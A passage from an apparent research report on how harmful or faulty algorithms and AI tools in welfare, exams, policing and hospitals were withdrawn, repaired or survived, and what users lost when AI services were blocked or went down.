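Legal Aid of Arkansas sued in federal court over the lack of explanation, then in state court in January 2017. The lawsuits made the state reveal how the algorithm worked and exposed obvious errors, such as mishandling diabetes and miscoding cerebral palsy. State officials defended the algorithm as more consistent than nurses, who might give different hours to people with the same needs.

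In May 2018 the state judge struck down the rule that had introduced the algorithm, because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change. The judge did not rule that the hours were too low. Officials tried to bring the algorithm back with an emergency rule, which the judge also blocked. The state stopped using RUGs at the end of 2018, about three years after it began.

### England's exam grades, 2020

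England cancelled its school exams in March 2020 because of COVID-19. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had teachers predict each student's grade and rank the students in each subject. It expected the predictions to be generous, so for most classes it used only the ranking. A statistical model took the school's results from recent years, adjusted them for how well the 2020 students had done in earlier exams, and assigned grades in order of rank. A brilliant student at a school that rarely got top grades was therefore unlikely to receive one. Very small classes kept their teachers' predictions, which helped private schools, where such classes are more common.

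In July the House of Commons education committee warned that the process could disadvantage some groups of students. Scotland published grades from a similar process on August 4 and, after an outcry, dropped it on August 11. Two days later England published its A-level results, on which university places depend. The model had lowered about 39% of the teachers' predictions. Students protested outside the education ministry while ministers called the system robust. On August 17 the government gave each student the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's.

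Officials abandoned the exam model four days after the first English results. All the students got their grades on the same morning, and many could find out what their teachers had predicted. In Australia, by contrast, people received letters about false debts one at a time, and some believed they owed the money. In Arkansas, nobody outside the state government could see how the algorithm worked until lawyers forced the state to explain it.

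Some algorithms were also easier to replace than others. Exam boards already held the teachers' grades, so they could replace the model's grades within days. In Arkansas, officials scrambled to develop a new way to allocate care after the ruling.

No controlled trial decided any of the three cases. A medical trial tests whether a treatment helps patients on average, whereas a court asks whether the state had a lawful basis for taking money or care from a particular person. A court can therefore reject an algorithm that is more accurate on average than the officials it replaced, or allow one that does a lot of harm if the agency follows the right procedure.

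### Two recent shutdowns

New York City's MyCity chatbot, which advised business owners, took much longer to withdraw than the exam model, although few other systems depended on it. In 2024, journalists from The Markup and THE CITY showed that it told businesses to break the law. The city kept it online, which Julia Stoyanovich, a researcher at New York University, called "reckless and irresponsible" in NYU's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*. Mayor Eric Adams argued that improvements would make it the best chatbot, according to TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York's functionally unusable business*.

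His successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in January 2026 that he would end the chatbot, at a press conference about a $12 billion budget gap. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that it cost around half a million dollars and that the city had not yet set a date for taking it down. Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable", so its faults clearly mattered, but they had been public for almost two years and the decision came only after the mayor changed. Mamdani acknowledged that the saving, about 0.004% of the gap, could not close it.

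Støyva (2026) reported on July 2, in *Tilsyn stengte KI-system hos dansk politis e-tjeneste*, that the Danish police intelligence service, PET, had to close an AI system after security problems came to light. The system had stored personal data that employees could retrieve by prompting it, according to a Danish social media post quoted in PulseAugur's *Danish intelligence agency PET shuts down AI system over data leak risks*. The post attributes the finding to a report by the body that oversees Denmark's intelligence services. The people whose data the system held could hardly have noticed the problem, and neither could an outside journalist. For secret systems like this one, an inspector with access is probably the only outsider who could realistically give the first warning.

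### What remains after an algorithm has gone

Johnson and colleagues found that, in most cases, organizations did not reconsider past decisions after abandoning an algorithm. To the researchers' knowledge, employers did not rescreen the résumés that an algorithm had rejected, and agencies did not reopen closed child welfare investigations. The exceptions include England's exam grades and Idaho, where the settlement restored people's original care budgets.

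Most organizations that abandoned an algorithm paid no compensation. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three plaintiffs, but hundreds of others whose care it had cut received nothing. interRAI, which developed the algorithm, paid none of the settlement, so a vendor in that position has little financial reason to be more careful with its next customer.

Australia did much more, but slowly. In 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million and agreed to pay another A$112 million to settle a class action. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Refunds were possible because the government had a record of every debt it had collected. An employer that has deleted its rejected applications could not do the same.

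The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how long the aftermath of a harmful algorithm can last. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority flagged possibly fraudulent benefit claims with a self-learning algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. This was a different system from the one that a Dutch court stopped in 2020 on privacy grounds. A parliamentary committee concluded that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros (summarized in Frimpong, 2026, *AI Debris*). The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The government promised each family €30,000, but reports that year indicated that fewer than half of the recognized victims had received any payment.

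Frimpong also cites more than 1,600 cases in which youth services removed children from affected families, and treats these removals as a consequence of the scandal. Statistics Netherlands later compared affected families with similar ones and did not find that the scandal had made child protection measures more likely. The 1,600 figure is therefore a poor measure of how many removals the scandal caused.

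The algorithm was also only part of the cause. It selected families for checks, but officials then applied a harsh rule under which a small paperwork error could mean repaying a whole year's benefit. Switching off the algorithm would have changed which families the authority checked without making their treatment less severe.

Frimpong calls what outlasts a withdrawn system "AI debris" and divides it into six kinds:

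- lost public trust
- responsibility that nobody has accepted
- lost human skill
- false classifications that stay in the records
- work routines built around the system
- continuing disadvantage for the people it harmed

False records are easy to overlook. If an algorithm wrongly marks someone as a fraud risk and an official copies the mark into that person's file, later officials may rely on it without knowing its source. A new algorithm trained on those files could repeat the old one's mistakes.

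The paper is mainly conceptual and doesn't measure how common these effects are. Its other example is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017, which learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". Frimpong acknowledges that nobody has documented how the tool affected Amazon's hiring after its withdrawal, so any lasting influence is an inference. The paper also proposes a checklist for shutting down a system, which includes keeping a record of its decisions, giving people a way to contest them, and naming someone responsible for the aftermath. The checklist seems sensible even without measurements, because an organization that deletes the record can't later find the people it harmed.

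Tools can also survive after customers drop them. In 2020 the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, which predicted where crimes would occur. Its maker renamed itself Geolitica and replaced the slogan "The Predictive Policing Company" with "Data-Driven Community Policing". Public records showed that dozens of other US cities had contracts with the company, many previously undisclosed. In 2023 another police technology firm, SoundThinking, bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property, and Johnson and colleagues report that SoundThinking still maintains versions of the algorithms.

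Bans can weaken as well. Redden and colleagues counted 13 American cities that had banned facial recognition, mostly for police. New Orleans passed a ban in December 2020, then in July 2022 let police use the technology to investigate violent crimes. Virginia restricted local police in 2021 and loosened the rules a year later. Supporters of the changes pointed to rising crime. In 2025 the Washington Post reported that New Orleans police had been receiving live alerts from a private network of facial recognition cameras, although the city allowed them only to search for specific suspects. A ban on use leaves the product on the market, so the ban lasts only while it has political support and someone is willing to enforce it.

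### When repair is better than abandonment

Abandoning an algorithm usually means returning its decisions to people, who also make mistakes and can discriminate. Their mistakes may be harder to find, because an auditor can run the same case through an algorithm a thousand times but can't do that with a caseworker. Some critics answer that greater accuracy doesn't make a surveillance system acceptable. That is a good argument against tools whose purpose is the problem, but it is weaker when everyone agrees that somebody has to make the decision, such as who gets home care.

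Dropping an algorithm can also preserve an unfair arrangement. Boston school officials used one to plan bus routes that would spread convenient pickup times more equally among communities. They had not consulted parents, who protested the disruption, and the city dropped the plan. Officials then began working out new schedules with parents, but the old inequality remained in the meantime.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares an algorithm with the human decisions it would replace. Judges in New York City decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and state law requires them to consider only the risk that the defendant won't return to court. The team trained an algorithm to predict that risk, using records from 2008 to 2013, and tested it on cases not used in training. If the city had jailed the same number of people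 but used the algorithm to choose them, missed court dates would have fallen by up to 24.7%. Or the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed dates.

Such a study is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if they had been released. The researchers dealt with this partly by using differences between judges. Cases are assigned more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers started with the people whom lenient judges released, had the algorithm choose which of them to jail as well, and found that it still did better than stricter judges.

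This was a simulation, and no court used the algorithm. Judges may ignore a risk score, which would reduce the gain. The result still shows that human judgment can be a weak standard, and that an organization should measure how well people decide before giving decisions back to them.

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. The state later reviewed the accusations, and Robert Charette reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2018 that 85% of the 40,195 made by the system alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 in which a person had been involved. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so human involvement may not explain the whole gap. An error rate of 44% is also terrible, but the gap gives some support to the legislature's decision in 2017 to require manual fraud assessments.

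After the government replaced the algorithm's grades with teachers' grades in 2020, about 38% of A-level grades in England were A or A*, up from about 25% the year before. Teachers did not apply a common standard, so students at strict schools probably lost out to students at generous ones. The algorithm was also unfair, and no exam results exist to show which method came closer to what students would have earned. The argument for teachers' grades was mostly that students could accept a judgment of their own work more easily than one based on their school's past results.

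Repair makes most sense when the fault is specific and someone can check the correction, which seems true of a current Dutch case. The country's justice inspectorate, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, began supervising algorithms partly because of the childcare benefits scandal, according to its *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering*. It then examined OxRec, which probation officers use to estimate whether a suspect or convicted person will reoffend. According to its *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), someone had swapped formulas in one of the algorithms, so it had never predicted the risk accurately. The errors led to a wrong assessment of risk in about a quarter of recommendations.

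The probation service paused OxRec in February 2026 and plans to bring it back once it has made the improvements, because the government believes that the algorithm makes advice more efficient and consistent. The swapped formulas are easy to correct, but correcting them won't show that the tool predicts better than an experienced officer. The service could test this during the pause, while officers are making their own assessments, by running the corrected formulas on the same people and later checking which predictions were more accurate.

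## Clinical algorithms that were corrected or removed

Two algorithms that American hospitals used every day turned out to be faulty. One warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Its vendor repaired it, but four years after outside researchers exposed its faults, more than 100 health care organizations still ran the old version. The other, an equation that estimates how well the kidneys work, adjusted for race until kidney specialists agreed on a new equation in 2021. Transplant centers then had to correct the waiting times of patients whom the old equation had delayed.

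### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Each hospital sets the minimum score that triggers an alert. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. *Learning from AI's Failures*, by Halamka and Cerrato, quotes researchers who attributed the spread of such products to easy integration with the record software and loose federal rules.

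In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations there, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alerts on 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and doctors had already treated most of those in time. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, about one for every 38 patients it flagged.

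The researchers also measured how well the model ranked patients, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model gave the first a higher score 63% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so its scores partly reflected a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis.

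University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later Michigan study that tested that explanation. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. A warning would have helped most before anyone had ordered a blood culture, but when the researchers counted only scores from that period, the figure fell to 53%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*.

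Epic disputed the 2021 findings. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. It added that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The point about tuning is weak because a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than 67% of the cases, and no threshold can improve how the model ranks patients by risk.

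Epic had better evidence from hospitals that built careful routines around the alerts. It cited a 44% drop in the odds of dying from sepsis at one hospital and antibiotics that arrived about 40 minutes sooner at another. The first figure comes from a before-and-after study that used billing codes to identify sepsis cases, so the odds may have dropped because the hospital started to record milder cases. The second matches a randomized trial at MetroHealth, a public hospital in Cleveland, where pharmacists as well as doctors saw the alerts. A poor model may still speed up treatment if someone is ready to act on its alerts.

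### What hospitals did about it

Michigan's own hospital had paused the alerts before the study came out, after its nurses reported more than they could handle during the first wave of COVID-19. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that daily alerts across 24 hospitals rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Elsewhere, doctors ignored the alerts or hospitals turned them off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. One health system had about 30 false alarms for every true one. Bjarnason writes in *AI in healthcare* that it moved the alerts to a dedicated team, which watched the scores and contacted the ward when a patient seemed to be in trouble.

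Epic released a second version in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* describes company documents outlining changes that addressed the main criticisms. Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, and recommended that each hospital train the model on its own patients before using it.

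Many customers did not switch to version 2 of Epic's sepsis model. Epic reported that 125 organizations were using version 1 and 78 were using version 2 in May 2025, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). By August, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals had version 2, but more than 100 organizations still used the original, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The need to train version 2 on local data is probably one reason for the delay. Mass General Brigham, a large Boston health system, trained it on about 250,000 patient encounters, which a small hospital would struggle to match.

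Even the University of Michigan went back to version 1 after its pause. Wong and colleagues tested the new version at Michigan and three other health systems, all of which had used version 1 for live alerts until they switched. Michigan's data begin in November 2024, more than three years after its researchers published their criticism. The team would have preferred to run both versions silently and compare them, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Hospitals that considered version 1 poor evidently still preferred it to having no alerts.

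### How well the repair worked

Version 2 is clearly better. In 227,091 encounters across the four systems, it ranked patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time, compared with 65% to 84% for version 1. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, about twice the share for version 1. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

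With Version 2, staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. The alert threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so one hospital's threshold would not suit another. Version 2 also can't score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this left out 30% of sepsis cases.

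Dutta and colleagues found something similar in a silent test at Mass General Brigham, in which the model scored patients but staff did not see the results. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model flagged 21% of encounters and caught 82% of sepsis cases, and 11% of its flags were correct. The median warning time was 3.4 hours. The repair corrected much of the model's inaccuracy, but neither study measured whether version 2 helps patients survive, so it is not yet clear that the alerts are worth the trouble.

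Hospitals should not assume that outside tests will match a vendor's figures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several Epic models performed worse in hospitals than Epic had reported, and that their accuracy varied widely.

### The race adjustment in kidney estimates

Doctors usually judge kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that muscles make and kidneys remove. A high level suggests that the kidneys are clearing it slowly. Laboratories convert the level into an estimate of how many milliliters of blood the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. The estimate is around 100 for a healthy young adult. In the United States, a patient can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant at 20 or below.

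In the studies behind the older equations, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured kidney function. The researchers therefore added a multiplier for Black patients. In the widely used 2009 version it was 1.159. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per deciliter, the equation was:

estimate = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

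A 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5 has an estimate of 17.9 without the multiplier, so he can start to accumulate waiting time. If his record lists him as Black, the multiplier raises the estimate from the same blood test to 20.8, and he can't start accumulating time.

| Equation | Recorded as Black | Not recorded as Black |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 20.8 | 17.9 |
| 2021, without race | 19.2 | 19.2 |

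With the multiplier, his unadjusted estimate would have to fall to about 17.3 before the adjusted one reached 20. If his kidney function were falling by 3 points a year, he would qualify about 11 months later than a white man with identical results. In *From Algorithm to Bedside*, Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) count this equation among several medical formulas whose race terms have often put Black patients at a disadvantage.

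Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston dropped the multiplier on its own in 2017, and other hospitals followed, so a patient's estimate could depend on the hospital. In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology, the main US patient organization and professional society for kidney disease, set up a joint task force. In September 2021 it recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt a new equation, which researchers had refitted to the data without using race.

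Large organizations, including the Veterans Health Administration and the two biggest commercial laboratory companies, Labcorp and Quest Diagnostics, adopted the new equation within about a year. But most of the US laboratories that Genzen and colleagues surveyed in March 2022 had not yet switched.

Since July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for US transplant waiting lists, has barred transplant centers from using race-based estimates to decide when a patient qualifies. In January 2023 it gave centers a year to review the Black patients already on their lists. If old test results showed that a patient would have qualified earlier without the race multiplier, the center had to request that the patient's waiting time start from the earlier date. By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 Black candidates had been credited with an average of two more years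 of waiting time, according to the Associated Press.

The correction could not help patients who were unable to provide the old laboratory results it required, or those who had already died waiting. It also did not increase the supply of kidneys, so moving some patients up the list meant that others waited longer.

### Was the new equation more accurate?

Scientists who objected to the change had a serious point. Inker and colleagues, who published the new equation in 2021, compared both equations with direct measurements of kidney function. The old equation overestimated function by a median of 3.7 points in Black participants and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 points in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. The difference in median error between the groups grew from about 3 points to 7.5 and changed direction.

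Whether that is worse depends on the decision. An underestimate may bring a Black patient earlier specialist care and a place on the transplant list, but it may also lead a doctor to withhold a useful drug or reduce its dose. For other patients, an overestimate could delay the diagnosis of kidney disease. The equations were about equal by a looser standard, with at least 85% of estimates in each group within 30% of the measured value. Simply deleting the multiplier would have been less accurate, underestimating kidney function by 7.1 points in Black participants.

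Some European specialists advised laboratories there not to adopt the new equation, because it would make estimates less accurate for most of their patients. For the long term, the task force recommended using cystatin C, a second substance in the blood, more widely. Equations that combine it with creatinine are more accurate and don't require the patient's race, but the test costs more and fewer laboratories offer it.

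The kidney equation was only partly a case of replacement in the sense used for drugs, because the new equation was fairer in principle but not clearly more accurate. Specialists mainly objected to giving two people with the same blood test different results because of race, and that objection did not need a trial to support it.

### Why one correction spread faster

The strength of the evidence doesn't explain the difference. Researchers had shown that version 1 of the sepsis model missed most cases, while the evidence on the accuracy of the two kidney equations was mixed. But switching was much more practical for the kidney equation.

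Laboratories had a ready substitute that used the same blood test and a published formula, so they needed no new equipment, license or local training. Once a laboratory updated its software, every doctor who ordered the test received the new estimate automatically. Each organization using the sepsis model, by contrast, had to decide whether to upgrade and, if it did, train the new version, choose a threshold and prepare its staff.

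Kidney doctors also had one body whose recommendation most of them accepted, and Epic's customers had no equivalent. Epic could recommend version 2, but it had a commercial interest and had defended version 1. Hospitals unhappy with Epic can now consider rivals, including a sepsis device from Bayesian Health that the FDA cleared on April 30, 2026, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record. Adopting a rival product would require a new contract and another round of testing.

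The transplant network could require centers to act, and old blood tests showed which patients the equation had delayed. No authority required hospitals to stop using the old sepsis model or look for the patients it had missed. Such a search might have helped families understand what happened, but it could not have undone a delay in giving antibiotics.

Two cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, but the kidney case allows one comparison. Many laboratories had not followed the task force's recommendation after six months. Transplant centers, which had to meet a deadline set by a rule, corrected thousands of waiting times in little more than a year. This suggests that a recommendation is enough to start a change but a mandate helps finish it.

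### How many hospitals check their AI tools

A hospital can correct a tool only if it knows how the tool performs. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a national survey in which 71% of US hospitals said they used predictive AI in 2024. The table covers only that 71%.

| What hospitals checked | At least some models, 2023 | All or most models, 2023 | At least some models, 2024 | All or most models, 2024 |
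|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% |
| Performance after launch | Not asked | Not asked | 79% | 58% |

These figures are probably optimistic. About half of the hospitals responded, usually through the chief information officer, and a hospital could count anything from a brief yearly check to a continuous audit as monitoring. Another 18% did not know whether anyone monitored their models after launch. An earlier study of the 2023 data, summarized by MedTech Dive, found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them on their own data. Abdelqader and colleagues write that most deployed clinical AI tools never get a systematic second evaluation. They cite no count, but this could be true even if most hospitals do some monitoring.

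Hospitals also have a growing number of AI tools to monitor. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI by 2025, and that those hospitals had about nine uses for it on average. The most common use was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. A hospital with enough staff to monitor one sepsis model closely may not have enough to monitor nine different tools, whose accuracy can also decline as patients and procedures change.

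Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024) point out in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* that hospitals have often waited for users to complain. Michigan's nurses gave such a warning in 2020. Complaints reveal excessive alerts but not missed cases, because a missed case produces no alert for users to notice. Davis and colleagues recommend treating complaints as a last resort, after designing models to stay stable, preparing for known changes such as software updates, and tracking accuracy automatically.

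### What health systems retired in 2025

No national survey counts the AI tools that hospitals have dropped. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25* collected accounts from executives instead:

- FMOL Health in Louisiana cancelled a billing tool before launch because it was much harder to install than the vendor had said.
- Baptist Health South Florida dropped a virtual assistant that guided patients to the right kind of care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and in 90% of cases it suggested urgent or emergency care when better options were available.
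- City of Hope, a California cancer center, replaced a commercial documentation tool with its own because of concerns about security and privacy.
- Mahaska Health in Iowa gave up separate AI pilots that had not proved themselves in daily work or that Epic was likely to duplicate.

Only the Baptist Health account describes bad advice to patients, and that tool may have been easy to drop because it was little used. The other accounts involve cost, privacy or a better alternative, and FMOL Health never put its tool into use. Executives are also unlikely to volunteer accounts of tools that hurt someone. John Muir Health in California kept several pilots going despite poor adoption and disappointing results, because the vendors were still improving them. That may prove wise, but vendors can keep promising improvements indefinitely.

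### Stop rules set in advance

A stop rule would limit such promises by specifying in advance which result would make a hospital pause a tool. The rule also needs a schedule for checking results and a person with the authority to pause the tool. Safety boards in medical trials have long applied similar rules to early results.

Several recent proposals recommend triggers or decision points for AI. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* lists possible triggers, including more false positives, important missed cases and unacceptable differences between groups of patients, and calls for a named owner. *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* advises public health agencies to specify in advance which patterns would lead to retraining or suspension. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, suggest decision points from the first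 purchase to routine monitoring, but acknowledge that nobody has formally validated their framework.

No hospital appears to have published evidence that a stop rule made it withdraw a harmful tool sooner or led to better results for patients. Michigan paused its tool in 2020 because nurses complained, not because the tool had crossed a limit set beforehand. The case for stop rules therefore relies on their success in trials and on the reasonable idea that people judge a bad result more honestly if they have defined it in advance.

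Suppose a hospital has 60 sepsis cases a month and a model that normally catches 60% of them. The hospital pauses the model after any month in which it catches fewer than half. A model working normally would fall below that limit by chance in about 4% of months, which gives it roughly a 40% chance of at least one needless pause in a year. Judging three months of cases together would cut that yearly chance to about 1%, but a model that suddenly became much worse could then run for up to three months before the hospital paused it. A small hospital with five cases a month would have to pool its results with other hospitals to use such a rule.

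Accuracy is also hard to measure after launch. Wong and colleagues warn that an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and their definition of sepsis relied partly on those orders. A false alarm could then be recorded as a correct prediction. A hospital could avoid this by regularly scoring patients for a period without showing doctors the alerts, but only if it still has another way to screen for sepsis.

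## What happened when users lost an AI system they relied on

People can keep a tool running because they fear losing it, as seems to have happened with Epic's first sepsis model, so it matters how much they would lose without it. That is hard to measure when an organization chooses when to stop, because it usually prepares first. Researchers have instead studied sudden interruptions unrelated to how well the tool worked, such as a government block, service outages and days on which clinics switched their AI off. Most of the losses they found were modest or brief. But the US military needed more than seven months to remove a single company's models in 2026, even though rival models were available.

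### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, citing privacy concerns, and lifted the block in late April after OpenAI responded to them. Programmers in nearby countries kept their access, so economists could estimate the block's effect by subtracting the change in those programmers' work from the change in Italian programmers' work, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if the share of Italian programmers who submitted code on a given day fell from 24% to 23% while the share in nearby countries rose from 24% to 25%, the estimated effect would be a drop of two percentage points.

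Two economists at Monash University in Australia studied this twice and got different answers. In the first version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed about 8,200 people in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

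The 50% drop applies only to releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download, and only to users who listed a company or other organization on their profile. These users made a release on about 2.4% of days, and the block lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity and the amount of code they submitted did not change significantly. Users who listed no organization showed no effect.

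Many Italians looked for a way around the block. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. The increase faded over the next three days. Use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-detect entry points to an anonymity network, was about 9% higher over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that developers lost two days finding a workaround and then carried on as before. That is plausible, but the search data cover the whole country, so they can't show that the same developers regained access.

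The second version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), replaced the first. It enlarged the sample to more than 36,000 users, added Spain, and compared the four working days after the block with four in the week before. Kreitmeir and Raschky now found no significant change in overall output, but Italian users resolved fewer of the problems that people had reported in their software. The chance that a user closed such an issue on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, against an average of 1.4%.

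Less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of the code they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's programming answers at the time were often wrong in ways that beginners could not spot, so losing it saved them trouble. They cite a test in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly. They also acknowledge that the chatbot may simply have distracted these users. Their measure of experience was crude, since it counted anyone who had opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later as less experienced.

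Because a software feature may take weeks to build, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's four-week ChatGPT block until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT lowered productivity, measured by new projects and code contributions, by 6.4%, and the uptake of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code and discussing problems rose by 9.6%.

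Bonabi and colleagues found that ChatGPT raised novices' output most, which contradicts the earlier result. Both findings could be true if beginners worked better for a few days without it and then got stuck on problems they would have taken to the chatbot. The two teams also used different comparison countries and different measures of output, so the disagreement may have nothing to do with how long each study ran. The longer study is the better guide to a lasting withdrawal, but a longer period also gives other differences between countries, such as holidays and project deadlines, more time to affect the result.

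The main objection to all three analyses is that GitHub does not record who used ChatGPT. If 30% of Italian developers had been using it and the rest were unaffected, an average drop of 6.4% would mean a drop of about 21% among its users. Those users could also still use other chatbots and GitHub Copilot, an AI tool made for writing code. The block therefore shows what happens when people lose one of several AI products, early in its history, and can easily get around the ban.

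Investors reacted far more strongly than programmers. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in Italian companies more exposed to the technology did about 9% worse during the block than shares in less exposed ones. Smaller and newer companies suffered most. Lost work can't explain a gap that large, because a company valued at 15 times its yearly profit would lose only about 0.6% of its value if it earned nothing for a month. Investors probably feared a long block or stricter rules afterwards, so the 9% is better evidence of what they expected than of what companies lost.

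### Outages lasting a few hours

AI services fail often enough to provide many smaller experiments. The registry of outages in *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) includes 709 disruptions at 17 model developers between January 2025 and October 2026, each lasting from one hour to a day. At least one of these developers had such a disruption in about 14% of all hours.

Wu compared the registry with the activity of people who run automated trading programs on Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger of transactions). These traders write programs that profit from small price differences between exchanges or from other people's pending trades. The ledger records when a trader releases a new program and when existing programs trade, so Wu could separate the effect of an outage on writing software from its effect on running it.

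When Anthropic or OpenAI had an eight-hour disruption, the number of traders releasing a new program that day fell to 67% of its usual level (95% confidence interval 49% to 92%). It was 66% two days later and 123% on the third day. Wu attributes this pattern to traders writing and testing programs before releasing them. An outage during final testing delays a release planned for that day, while an outage during writing delays one planned for a day or two later, and traders then catch up. Programs already in use exploited price differences at 99% of their normal rate (96% to 102%), presumably because they don't consult a language model before each trade.

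The ledger doesn't show which traders used AI, so the link is indirect. It is still fairly convincing, because the same traders released other kinds of software at close to the normal rate. It is less clear whether they lost work or only postponed it. Releases were down by 15% over the four days, but the confidence interval ran from 31% to almost zero, and the rebound on the third day could have been chance. One type of live trading also doesn't fit the pattern. Programs that seize collateral from borrowers whose loans have become too risky were much less active during outages. Such seizures depend on sudden price movements, which may have been rarer then, and Wu does not explain the shortfall.

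Stock traders seem to rely on chatbots more directly. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) compared five-minute intervals inside and outside ChatGPT outages and found that individual investors' trading volume was 5.6% lower during outages. Singapore Management University describes a study by one of its professors in which overall trading volume fell by roughly 10%. However, investors who trade less because a chatbot is down may be no worse off.

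Outages had a different effect in customer support. Wu reports that Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it failed. They had apparently learned from its suggestions. Agents read each suggested reply before sending it, which gives them a chance to learn, whereas a programmer who accepts a long block of code may learn little from it.

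All these studies are limited evidence about withdrawal. People who expect a service to return in a few hours can put off their work, do something else, or wait, and they have no reason to retrain or buy a substitute. An outage therefore shows who uses a system and how quickly they feel its absence, but it provides little evidence of how well they would manage after a month without it.

### Endoscopists working without AI

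The most widely discussed evidence that people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI software can help doctors find adenomas by marking suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

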